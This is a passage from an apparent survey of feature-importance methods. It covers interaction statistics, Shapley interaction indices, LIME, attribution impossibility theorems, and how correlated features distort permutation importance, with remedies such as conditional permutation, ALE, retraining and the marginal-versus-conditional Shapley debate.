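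Another version of the statistic tests one feature against all the others at once, and Friedman and Popescu recommend starting with it. The analyst then tests pairs only for features that interact with something, and groups of three only for features that interact with several others. They tried this on 5,000 simulated rows with 100 features, of which only eight affected the outcome. Three of the eight interacted as a group, two interacted as a pair, and three had separate effects. They found evidence of interactions for the five interacting features and none for the others they displayed. Further tests showed that the three grouped features interacted jointly and not just in pairs.

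A fitted model can contain accidental interactions, so Friedman and Popescu also estimate how large H would be by chance. They fit an additive model, create artificial outcomes by adding its shuffled errors back to its predictions, train a full model on these outcomes and calculate H again. Anyone who can query a model can compute H, but this check also requires the training data and retraining the model.

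*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports that the H statistic missed a known interaction between x1 and x2 in a boosted-tree model on a standard simulated dataset. H ranked the pairs (x8, x9) and (x7, x10) highest, although none of those four features affected the outcome. The paper's own measure, also based on partial dependence, identified the right pair.

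One likely cause is that H² divides by the two features' joint variation. When both features barely affect the output, that variation is tiny, and a small accidental interaction can make up most of it. Friedman and Popescu's advice to test only features that matter overall would have excluded those pairs. They also suggest dividing by the variance of the model's output if the analyst cares only about influential interactions. For debt and income, this changes H² from 0.24 to 0.19, which matches the interaction's share in the Sobol' table.

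#### Shapley interaction indices

For a single prediction, game theory offers interaction indices that extend Shapley values to pairs and larger groups. They start from the same numerical check that showed an interaction in AND:

δᵢⱼ(T) = f(T and both) − f(T and i) − f(T and j) + f(T)

T is a set of other features that already have their new values. In the loan model, δ for debt and income is 4 whether or not the applicant missed a payment, and δ for the other two pairs is always 0. The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of δ over all sets T, so it is 4 for debt and income and 0 for the other pairs.

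Adding these pair values to the ordinary Shapley values gives 2 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 11, which counts the interaction twice. Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley–Taylor index to avoid this. When the explanation includes only single features and pairs, the index assigns each feature the effect of changing it alone from the baseline, and assigns the rest to the pairs. For the loan model, the single-feature values are 2, 1 and 0, the same as in the original one-at-a-time chart, and the pair of debt and income is assigned the 4 missing from that chart. The values now add up to 7 and reproduce the model's formula.

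The result is this clean because the loan model has no interaction among three features. When an explanation stops at pairs, it has to put any larger interaction somewhere, and the indices disagree about where. *SHAP-IQ* (2023), which proposes a common way to approximate several of these indices, notes that the Shapley–Taylor index favours the largest groups it allows. *Faith-Shap* (2022) instead chooses the values that best fit the model's outputs, subject to adding up correctly. For the product x1·x2·x3, which rises from 0 to 1 when all three features change, the indices give:

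| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of all six values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2½ |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Faith-Shap gives each feature a negative value, although no feature ever lowers the output. The negative values offset the pairs' values, which add up to 1½. A reader who doesn't know which index produced a chart could misjudge whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

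#### The number of groups

Going from 10 features to 100 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950 and the number of groups of three from 120 to 161,700. An image divided into 196 patches has 19,110 pairs. The number of queries needed to calculate the Shapley-based indices exactly grows exponentially with the number of features. The H-statistic avoids this exponential growth, but calculating it directly on 1,000 rows takes a million queries for each pair, because it averages over all the rows at each of 1,000 points.

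Dhamdhere and colleagues save time by sampling feature orders, or by testing interactions only among the features with the largest individual attributions. The second shortcut can miss features whose individual attributions are near zero because their interactions raise the output in some settings and lower it in others.

Even with unlimited computing time, a list of thousands of pairs would explain little. Interaction indices are easier to use when the analyst has a pair in mind. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a negation such as "not" and the word it modifies, which should interact in any network that judges a text's sentiment; if they don't, the network needs fixing. Researchers have since adapted such methods to language models.

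### LIME and interactions

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is another widely used method that varies features together. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. It creates random variations of one input, queries the model on each, and fits a simple substitute model, usually a linear one, to the results. The importance chart shows the linear model's coefficients.

LIME changes several features at once, but it fits a linear model, which has one coefficient per feature and none for a pair. People sometimes credit it with capturing interactions because it changes features together. PwC's white paper *The $15 trillion question* makes this claim when contrasting LIME with basic sensitivity analysis, even though it also says that LIME fits a linear model.

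Fitting a linear model to all eight loan applicants, with equal weights, shows what happens to the interaction. The best fit is:

−1 + 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 2·x3

The interaction raises the coefficients of debt and income, as it raised their Shapley values, but the formula doesn't show that their effects depend on each other. The linear model is off by exactly 1 point for every applicant. For example, it gives the applicant with no problems a score of −1 instead of 0, and the applicant with all three a score of 6 instead of 7.

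LIME normally gives more weight to variations close to the original input and shrinks the coefficients, so its numbers would differ from these. Giving more weight to variations close to the applicant with all three problems would move the coefficients of debt and income towards 5 and 4, the values shown in the backward one-at-a-time chart. An analyst can check the size of the linear model's errors to see whether it is missing something, and can add a product term for a pair of features suspected of interacting. ContextCite's linear regression on randomly shortened prompts has the same limitation because it also estimates one weight per source.

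### The impossibility theorems

Attributions that add up to the right total can still be a poor guide to what happens when a feature changes. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for some questions they can be no better than a guess. They consider a user who has the attributions for one input and wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by no more than a small distance δ. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether raising or lowering a number on the application would help.

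The main theorem has several conditions:

- The attribution method is complete, meaning that the values add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline.
- The method is also "linear" in a special sense. If the model is additive, each feature's value depends only on that feature's own function and baseline.
- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes some values of it that lie more than δ away.
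- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour the user wants to test with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. Neural networks of moderate size meet the last one, because networks built from the common ReLU unit are piecewise linear.

Under these conditions, no rule that uses the attributions to decide between two descriptions of the local behaviour, such as "rising" and "falling", can guarantee better performance than a coin toss. Across all possible models, the rate of correct detections it can guarantee is no higher than the rate of false alarms it may produce.

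The attribution depends on the model's behaviour far from the input as well as near it. Consider a model with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0). If the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, the attribution is 1. If the output instead rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1 at the input and keeps falling, the attribution is still 1, but increasing the feature further lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a model exists for every combination of attribution and local behaviour.

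This is a worst-case result, and a user may know enough about the model to exclude the worst cases. If the model is linear, for instance, these methods recover its behaviour exactly. The same paper shows that errors can also be common on average. For the one-feature models f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, any complete and linear method gives the wrong sign for the slope at x = 1 in at least a quarter of cases, under a mild condition on the baseline.

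Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, perhaps because the models were simple enough for a local slope to describe them. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

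To establish the correct answers, the researchers made 20 copies of each input, changed one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, kept the others fixed and queried the network. They therefore judged Shapley values against a one-at-a-time analysis. This suits their questions, which concern a change in one feature for one input, but it would not suit a user who wants to divide the difference between two outputs among all the features, which is what Shapley values were designed to do.

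The theorem doesn't cover the loan features because they have only two values, but they show the same mismatch. The Shapley value of unstable income is 2, while changing income alone moves the score by 4 for the applicant with all three problems and by 0 for the applicant with none. Querying the model before and after the income change gives the right answer for each applicant.

For continuous features, a few queries could miss a narrow spike in the output, so Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many are enough. They assume a limit L on how fast the output can change and look for a change of at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. Testing n random values never produces a false alarm, and it detects a real change with a probability of at least:

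1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a probability of 92%. This procedure is one-at-a-time analysis with several random step sizes. When ten features may change together, such as ten pixels that a watermark covers, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and they show that no method can do much better in the worst case.

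## The case that changes must respect correlation

Most methods that vary several features together choose each feature's new value without regard to the others, which is called independent replacement. If the features are correlated, this creates combinations that rarely or never occur in the data, no matter how many features change at once. Borgonovo and colleagues give the example of a shuffled dataset that contains retired children, or people who finished high school before they were born.

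Correlation between features can make an importance chart misleading in two ways. It can split the credit for one underlying quantity among several features, so that each looks minor. It can also force the analyst to query the model at inputs unlike its training data, where its outputs may be meaningless. Either problem can occur without the other, and some remedies for the second make the first worse.

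### Diluted credit

Suppose a model predicts the risk of mould in a greenhouse from five thermometers and a humidity sensor, all scaled from 0 to 1:

f = (t1 + t2 + t3 + t4 + t5)/5 + 0.5·h

The five thermometers hang side by side and show nearly the same reading. Raising one of them from 0 to 1 moves the output by 0.2, while raising the humidity moves it by 0.5, so humidity has the longest bar. But when the greenhouse warms up, all five readings rise together and the output changes by 1, twice the effect of humidity. With ten thermometers, each thermometer's bar would shrink to 0.1.

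The linear model's outputs are all correct here, and a single faulty thermometer really would change them this little. The mistake is to read the five short bars as evidence that temperature hardly matters.

According to *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, the statistician Bradley Efron showed in a study of gene activity and prostate cancer that useful features can have low importance scores when different combinations of features predict the outcome.

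### Extrapolation

Querying a model at combinations of values unlike any it was trained on is called extrapolation. A model with two features shows how much damage it can do:

f = x1 + x2 + 10·(x1 − x2)²

Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every row of the data. At (0.5, 0.5) the output is 1.0. Moving x1 alone to 1 raises the output by 3.0, to 4.0, and 2.5 of that increase comes from the squared term. Moving both to 1 raises the output by only 1.0, to 2.0.

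The squared term is zero in every training row, so the data don't constrain its coefficient. A coefficient of 0 or −10 would fit as well as 10, but moving x1 alone would then change the output by 0.5 or −2.0, respectively. The bar for x1 therefore depends almost entirely on this coefficient. Partial dependence doesn't solve the problem. If the rows are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the curve for x1 also rises by 3.0 between 0.5 and 1.

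This freedom also creates an opening for deception, because someone can shape a model's behaviour off the data to make such charts misleading.

In some datasets, one feature is calculated from others, so changing it alone produces impossible rows. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes telescopes that record images of light flashes in the atmosphere. One feature is the image's density, the logarithm of its total light divided by the product of its width and length. Shuffling density alone gives nearly every record a value that doesn't match its total light, width and length.

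Extrapolation can occur even when the features are independent. Molnar and colleagues give the example of a skewed feature with a few extreme values, such as income. An analyst who tests evenly spaced values across its range will place many of them in the gap between the ordinary rows and the outliers. Shuffling avoids this particular problem because it only reuses values from the data. Molnar and colleagues add that global methods usually give these unrealistic points the same weight as realistic ones when averaging.

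### Forests, neural networks and linear models

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), tested how correlation affects permutation importance on simulated data, where the right ranking is known. The data had ten features with values between 0 and 1, and the outcome was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the other five had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All the features were independent in one version of the data, while x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9 in another.

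Random forests, neural networks and linear models were trained on the data. The features x1 and x2 had the same weight as x3, x4 and x5, so correlation between x1 and x2 should not have changed their ranking. But for the random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked x1 and x2 higher when they were correlated.

For a linear model fitted by least squares, the researchers proved that the expected permutation importance depends only on a feature's coefficient and spread, not on its correlation with other features. A linear model's slopes are the same everywhere, including in regions without data. A forest or a neural network can fit the data well and still predict almost anything in those regions.

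To see how flexible models behave away from the data, Hooker and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on x1 and included a second feature, x2, that was correlated with x1. They averaged the predictions of 100 random forests. These predictions were sensible along the diagonal, where the data lay, but away from it they also changed with x2.

This happens because a tree cuts the feature space into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each one. A query at x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1 is far from the diagonal, so its rectangle must extend far enough to include some training rows. In some trees, those rows have x1 near 0.9, and the prediction is close to the correct 0.9. In others, they have x2 near 0.1 and therefore x1 near 0.1 too, so the prediction is far too low. The forest averages these predictions, which makes x2 appear to matter.

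Neural networks failed differently. When Hooker and colleagues trained 100 of them on the same kind of data, the networks' predictions disagreed much more away from the diagonal. The researchers compare this to high-degree polynomials, which oscillate wildly outside the range of the data. Shuffling a feature moves many inputs off the diagonal, where these fluctuations can make the feature look more important than it is.

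A similar disagreement appeared when the researchers trained a random forest on real data to predict the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked as important under ordinary permutation importance, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and trained a new forest before measuring the loss of accuracy. An analyst who used the first ranking to choose features might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which could have harmed later predictions. The correct ranking is not known for real data, so this comparison shows only that the choice of method matters.

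### How trees come to favour correlated features

Extrapolation is not the whole explanation for random forests, because the forest may already rely on the wrong features before anyone shuffles anything. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, traced this to the way trees grow. They simulated twelve features with these weights:

| Feature | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | X5 | X6 | X7 | X8 to X12 |
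|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −2 | 0 |

The first four features had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and the rest were independent. X4 had no effect of its own, but because it was correlated with X1, X2 and X3, its covariance with the outcome was 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8. X5 had a large weight but was independent of the other features, so its covariance was only −5. A tree chooses its first split by looking at one feature at a time, and X4 alone predicts the outcome better than X5 does.

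When each split in the forests could choose among several randomly selected features, the trees used X3 and X4 for their first split less often than X1 and X2, but more often than X5 and X6. The preference for X3 and X4 over X5 and X6 was weaker in later splits, because the tree had often used X1 or X2 already, but it did not disappear.

Ordinary permutation importance then gave the correlated features a second advantage. Shuffling X4 breaks both its link with the outcome and its link with the other features. Either break can reduce accuracy, but the analyst usually cares only about the first. In the simulation, the correlated features scored far higher than their weights justified, especially when few features were available at each split.

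Strobl and colleagues illustrate the difference with hospitals. Hospitals with more surgical complications also have more deaths, but an earlier study found that the correlation disappears after accounting for how ill the patients were. Adding the complication rate to a model that already includes severity of illness would improve its predictions little or not at all. Measuring that extra contribution requires comparing patients who are similar in other respects.

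### Conditional permutation

The remedy in the 2008 paper is to shuffle a feature only among similar rows. This is a form of conditional replacement, which gives a feature new values that are plausible in light of the others. For each tree in the forest, the procedure is:

1. Measure the tree's accuracy on rows that it did not see in training.
2. Collect the cutpoints that the tree uses for the features correlated with the one under study, and extend them across the whole feature space to form a grid.
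3. Shuffle the feature only among rows in the same grid cell.
4. Measure the accuracy again and record the fall.

The importance is the average fall over all the trees. The trees already contain the grid, so it doesn't have to be learned separately, but the method works only with tree-based models. Christoph Molnar and co-authors later proposed a version for any model. It trains a separate decision tree to predict the feature from the other features, then shuffles the feature within the subgroups at the ends of the branches. The analyst can also draw a partial dependence curve for each subgroup.

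Both versions assume that the feature is roughly independent of the others within each group. Large groups may still mix rows that differ too much for this to hold, while a group with only one row can't be shuffled.

In the twelve-feature simulation, conditional permutation gave X1 and X2 almost the same importance as X5 and X6, which matches the size of their weights. The scores of X3 and X4 fell but remained too high. Conditional permutation can't remove the trees' bias toward these features, because that bias is part of the model.

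Strobl and colleagues also applied the method to 310 amino-acid sequences, predicting whether each would bind to a target. The most important features stood out under either method, but the order just below them changed. The polarity of the third position rose from 11th place to 7th, overtaking two features correlated with influential ones.

An analyst has to decide which other features to hold roughly constant. In their tests, Strobl and colleagues included those whose correlation with the feature was at least 0.2. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, treat the threshold as an adjustable setting. Depending on the setting, the result ranges from a measure of what a feature adds to the others to something close to ordinary permutation importance. The R package described in *xplainfi* (2026) includes a similar generalization called relative feature importance,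 in which the analyst names the features to hold roughly constant. Naming none gives ordinary permutation importance, and naming all the other features gives the fully conditional version.

#### Sampling plausible values

Instead of grouping rows, an analyst can draw the replacement from a model of the feature's distribution given the other features. That distribution is hard to estimate when there are many features. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes a cheaper method:

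1. Train a model to predict the feature from the other features.
2. Calculate the residuals, which are the differences between the feature's actual and predicted values.
3. Give each row its own predicted value plus a residual drawn at random from the data.

This method requires one extra model per feature, and it works properly only if the residuals are independent of the other features. They are independent when the features jointly follow a normal distribution, but often aren't otherwise. For example, if incomes vary more among older people, the method will give some young people income deviations that are realistic only for older people.

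Residuals can also push a value outside its possible range. Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this by converting each feature's values to positions on a normal curve by rank. They then shuffle the residuals on that scale and convert the results back, so no result can fall below the lowest value in the data. They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence, that is, if the features are jointly normal after the conversion.

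#### The cost to correlated features

Conditional methods make realistic but smaller changes. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are each 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half, and they agree in 90% of rows. The outcome equals x1, and the model returns x1. Shuffling x1 freely changes it in half the rows, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.5. It also makes x1 and x2 disagree in half the rows, up from 10%.

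Shuffling x1 only among rows with the same value of x2 keeps the share of rows where the two features disagree at 10%, but it changes x1 in only 18% of rows, so the importance of x1 falls from 0.5 to 0.18. If the two features always agreed, this shuffling could not change x1, and its importance would be zero even though the model uses only x1.

Hooker and colleagues call this the compensation effect and accept it as a property of the methods they recommend. In the greenhouse with five thermometers that always agree, it reduces each thermometer's already diluted credit from 0.2 to 0.

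### Accumulated local effects

One way to avoid unrealistic rows is to average the model's output only over rows whose value of x1 is already close to the one being plotted. Hooker and colleagues warn that the resulting plot may attribute the effect of x2 to x1. For example, if a model returns x2 and ignores x1, but the two are equal in the data, the average output rises steadily with x1.

Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu published in 2020, solve this problem by averaging changes in the output instead of the output itself. The analyst takes these steps:

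1. Divide the feature's range into narrow intervals.
2. For each row, query the model with the feature at the lower end of the row's interval and again at the upper end, leaving the other features alone.
3. Average the differences between the two outputs within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains the value of interest.

In symbols, the curve at the value v is:

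ALE(v) = Σ average[f(upper end, other features) − f(lower end, other features)]

where the sum runs over the intervals up to v, and each average covers only the rows in that interval.

In the model with the squared term, a row where both features equal 0.55 falls in the interval from 0.5 to 0.6. Moving x1 from the lower end of this interval to the upper end raises the output from 1.075 to 1.175, a difference of 0.1. The difference varies slightly for other rows in the interval but averages 0.1 if the rows are evenly spread. The ALE curve for x1 therefore rises by 0.5 between 0.5 and 1, compared with 3.0 for the one-at-a-time change. The curve for x2 rises by the same amount, so together the curves account for the full change of 1.0 when both features move.

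For each feature, ALE needs two model queries per row, so 1,000 rows take 2,000 queries. Partial dependence at 20 values would take 20,000 for the same rows. ALE needs no retraining and no model of how the features depend on each other, but the analyst must choose the intervals. If they are too wide, some queries can fall far from the data. If they are too narrow, each contains few rows and the averages are noisy. The feature's values also need a natural order, which categories such as colours lack.

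ALE removes extrapolation but not dilution, so each thermometer's curve in the greenhouse still rises by only 0.2. Gradients and LIME also stay close to the data, but Hooker and colleagues note that they can miss a jump in the output at a threshold if no row is near it.

### Changing correlated features as a group

Changing correlated features together, as if they were one feature, fixes the problem of diluted credit. Raising all five thermometers together gives a single bar of 1, which correctly ranks above humidity's 0.5. In the model with the squared term, moving x1 and x2 together gives a change of 1.0, as in real rows. The method works on any model and needs fewer queries than changing each feature separately.

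For permutation importance, the analyst moves the whole group of values from one row to another, so the five readings in a row still come from the same moment. But if the group is correlated with features outside it, the readings may no longer fit the rest of the row.

Someone has to choose the groups, and a correlation cutoff can group a with c because both are correlated with b, even if a and c have little in common. The direction of the change also matters. If one feature normally falls when another rises, raising both creates the kind of unrealistic input that grouping should avoid. And if several thermometers are grouped, a single bar for temperature can't show that the model relies on only one of them, which would matter if that one broke.

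Separate importance scores for individual features can't replace a score for the features as a group. Take f = x1 + x2, where both features have a variance of 1. If their correlation is 0.9, the output has a variance of 3.8. If it is −0.9, the two features nearly cancel and the variance is only 0.2. Ordinary and conditional permutation each give the same single-feature scores in both cases. Hooker and colleagues reach the same conclusion for linear models in general. They say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain the model.

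### Retraining without the feature

Another way to avoid extrapolation is to delete the feature from the data, train a new model on what remains and measure how much the error rises. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. Neither the original model nor the new one has to make predictions for impossible rows, because each receives only real combinations of its features.

Two duplicates show the drawback. Let the outcome be y = a + 0.5·c, where a and c are independent yes-or-no features that take each value equally often. A third feature, b, is an exact copy of a. With enough data and a suitable training method, the results are:

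| Features removed before training | Mean squared error | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | |
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| a and b together | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Because a and b are duplicates, a model retrained without a uses b and predicts just as well, and vice versa. Each therefore has an importance of zero, while the weaker feature c ranks first. An analyst who discarded every feature with zero importance would lose the most important information in the dataset. Removing a and b together reveals how important that information is.

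Near-duplicates lose most of their importance too. For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and colleagues show that removing feature j raises the total squared error by approximately:

βⱼ² · Σ δᵢⱼ²

Here βⱼ is the feature's coefficient, and δᵢⱼ is the part of its value in row i that the other features can't predict. If the feature has a correlation of 0.9 with another, that part has 19% of the feature's variance, so the importance is 19% of what it would be without the correlation. At 0.99, the share is only 2%. Dividing the importance by this share would correct it for a linear model, but not exactly for other models, and for exact duplicates it would mean dividing zero by zero.

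Retraining requires a new model for each feature, which may be practical for a forest with 14 features but not for a large neural network. It also requires the training data and procedure, so someone who can only query the model can't do it. Random differences between training runs add noise. In one variation, the analyst shuffles the feature instead of deleting it, then retrains. This keeps the number of features the same and makes the two models easier to compare.

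Unlike a one-at-a-time chart, retraining also measures how well the training procedure can do without the feature. The original model may rely heavily on a feature that a new model could easily replace. Hooker and colleagues compared four methods: two ways of retraining, conditional replacement, and a combination of replacement and retraining. All four ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation, and lowered the scores of correlated features.

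### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation with 2,000 rows and averaged the results of 50 runs. They also calculated the correct conditional scores for the true formula. When the correlation between x1 and x2 rises from 0 to 0.9, the correct score for each of these two features falls from 0.167 to 0.033.

Ordinary permutation kept the scores of x1 and x2 close to 0.167 for the linear model and the neural network, and inflated them only for the random forest. The neural network explained about 99% of the variance, so it had learned the formula almost perfectly and may simply have extrapolated well. Conditional permutation after the conversion to a normal curve brought the scores close to 0.033 for the linear model and the neural network, while the forest's scores varied more.

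The same researchers found much larger distortions in a model of Boston house prices, a linear regression with a product term for every pair of features. It predicted new prices better than the neural network and random forest they compared it with. Ordinary permutation ranked the share of land zoned for large lots first, with an importance of about 220. The variance of the prices was only about 84, so shuffling this one feature made the predictions far worse than always guessing the average price. Conditional permutation reduced the feature's importance to 0.72 and ranked highway access and the property tax rate highest.

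SHAP values for the regression had the same problem. For one house with a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), the tax rate received a SHAP value of 448. The calculation used altered versions of the house, including one with a predicted price of about −1,000. Linear models are therefore safe from this kind of extrapolation only if they have no product terms. The neural network and the random forest were less affected overall, though in the network, highway access still scored about 300% higher under ordinary permutation than under conditional permutation.

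Conditional methods take more work, so it helps to know when ordinary permutation is good enough. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for scores that extrapolation has inflated. In a simulation, the two correlated features had much higher ordinary scores than conditional scores, while the two methods agreed on the independent features. The test found no sign of extrapolation for the independent features, with median p-values well above 0.5.

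#### Decorrelating during training

Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, change how the model learns rather than how the analyst queries it. In their opening example, the outcome is X1 + X2 plus noise. Three other features have no effect on the outcome, but each correlates at 0.8 with every other feature, while X1 and X2 correlate at only 0.5 with each other. The researchers trained random forests on 1,000 rows and scored each feature by how much the splits on it reduced the error during training. Over 1,000 repetitions, the irrelevant features received the highest average scores.

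The covariances help explain this. An irrelevant feature is correlated with both X1 and X2, so its covariance with the outcome is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, while that of X1 is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. When the researchers raised the correlation between X1 and X2 to 0.8, the covariance for X1 rose to 1.8 and the relevant features ranked first again.

The method gives more weight to rows with unusual combinations of values, so that the feature being studied is no longer correlated with the others in the weighted data. If two yes-or-no features agree in 90% of 1,000 rows, each of the 100 rows where they disagree gets a weight of 5, and each of the other 900 gets a weight of 0.56. All four combinations then have the same total weight. In a forest, the method recalculates the weights for each feature at every split. In a neural network, it recalculates them for one feature at a time on each small batch of training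 data.

The weighting makes the estimates less precise because a few rows count for so much. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted rows carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. Fröhlich and colleagues let the analyst set a minimum effective sample size. A high minimum favours accurate predictions, while lowering it favours importance scores that separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. The method can't separate two features that always agree, because there are no disagreeing rows to give extra weight to.

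In simulations, the weighting consistently improved the importance scores of forests and neural networks. The forests' predictions were about as accurate as before on ordinary data and often better on data with a different distribution. But the method has to run during training, so it can't explain a model that is already in use.

#### Disagreement over the right score

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object to conditional permutation because it can underestimate a feature's importance, which they consider as serious a problem as extrapolation. They raise the same objection to conditional Shapley values, which other critics fault for crediting features the model never uses. For f = β1·X1 + β2·X2, where both features have a variance of 1, they think the importance of X1 should be β1² whatever its correlation with X2. Their reasons are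 that a unit change in X1 always changes the output by β1, and that someone may later be able to change X1 without changing X2.

They also reject the requirement that importance scores add up to the variance of the output. If β1 and β2 are equal and the features have a strong negative correlation, the output hardly varies, so both scores would have to be close to zero. But changing either feature without the other would still change the output.

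Their measure builds on ALE. Averaging the local changes can hide interactions, as it does with partial dependence, so they add up the individual changes along many paths through the data without averaging them first. This produces a collection of curves for each feature, and the feature's importance is essentially the variance of that collection. They report that the measure's rankings agreed closely with those from ordinary permutation and Shapley values when the model extrapolated well, and were closer to reasonable definitions of the truth when it extrapolated poorly. The measure could also be orders of magnitude faster.

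Borgonovo and colleagues tested two other scores derived from ALE on their ten-feature simulation. One was far from the correct conditional values. The other gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5, as if there were no correlation. These equal scores are wrong for a conditional measure, which should score x1 and x2 much lower than the other three, but they are correct by Zhu and Apley's standard because all five features have the same weight.

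The choice of standard can depend on the field. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, found that ordinary permutation importance was unbiased when no feature was related to the outcome, but assigned higher importance to correlated features when some were. They do not call this a bias in every application. In genetics, markers close together on a chromosome are often correlated, and higher scores for a whole cluster of them may help researchers find the variant responsible.

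## The reply that breaking correlation is right when the model is the question

The dispute over correlated features is sharpest for Shapley values. Calculating them requires the model's output when only some features are known, so an analyst must fill in the rest. Drawing the missing values independently of the known ones can create the unrealistic rows described in the previous section, while drawing them conditionally on the known ones keeps the values plausible. Defenders of independent draws reply that an analyst who wants to understand the model should break the correlation, because it is a property of the data and not of the model.

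Researchers also call independent replacement "marginal", "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional replacement "observational" or "on-manifold". According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the choice between the two is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

### Setting an input by hand

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper defined SHAP with conditional replacement but approximated it with independent replacement, which is much easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that this was unnecessary because SHAP should have been defined with independent replacement.

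The argument relies on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Someone who sees a low reading on a barometer can expect rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't make it rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to the value x, to distinguish it from observing that X equals x.

Janzing and colleagues apply this to a model by separating a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. The two normally match, but an analyst can enter anything. An applicant's age may affect their income in the world, but typing a different age into the model leaves the number in the income field as it was. If the analyst sets the inputs in a group T and leaves the others alone, the expected output is therefore:

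E[output | do(inputs in T = chosen values)] = average of f(chosen values, other features drawn from the data)

With this method, called independent replacement, the other features stay correlated with each other but not with the inputs in T. The analyst doesn't need to know what causes what in the real world, because the entered numbers are the only causes of the model's output.

The same reasoning supports the one-at-a-time chart, which also shows what happens when someone sets an input by hand. The model's output for an unusual combination of inputs is a fact about the model, and sometimes an important one, as with the faulty thermometer in the greenhouse.

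### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Conditional replacement can give credit to a feature that isn't in the model's formula. Take the model f = x1, and suppose the data also contain a feature x2. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For a row where both equal 1, the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Conditional replacement | Independent replacement |
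|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.9 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when x2 alone is known. Conditional replacement then fills in x1 with values that average 0.9, since x1 tends to be high when x2 is high, while independent replacement uses values that average 0.

With conditional replacement, x1 adds 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.55. The model doesn't use x2, but x2 adds 0.9 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. With independent replacement, the values are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

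Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* that conditional replacement can assign credit to features the model doesn't use. In one example, a model returns y², and a rare row has x = 5 and y = 5. The output is 25, against an average of about 2.5, and conditional replacement divides the difference of 22.5 equally between y and the unused x. They also trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. Seven of its ten features had a coefficient of zero, but conditional replacement still assigned them non-zero values.

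This is consistent with the axiom that a feature which never changes the output gets a Shapley value of zero. The axiom applies to the expected outputs in the table, regardless of whether x2 appears in f, and x2 makes a difference of 0.9 in the conditional column. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that independent replacement does guarantee a value of zero for any feature the function doesn't depend on.

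Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst includes that the model doesn't use. If the data contained an exact copy of x1, x1 and the copy would each get half the credit, and with nine copies, each of the ten would get a tenth. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports a milder version of this effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When body mass index was added to the explanation but not to the model, it received some of the importance and the other features' shares fell.

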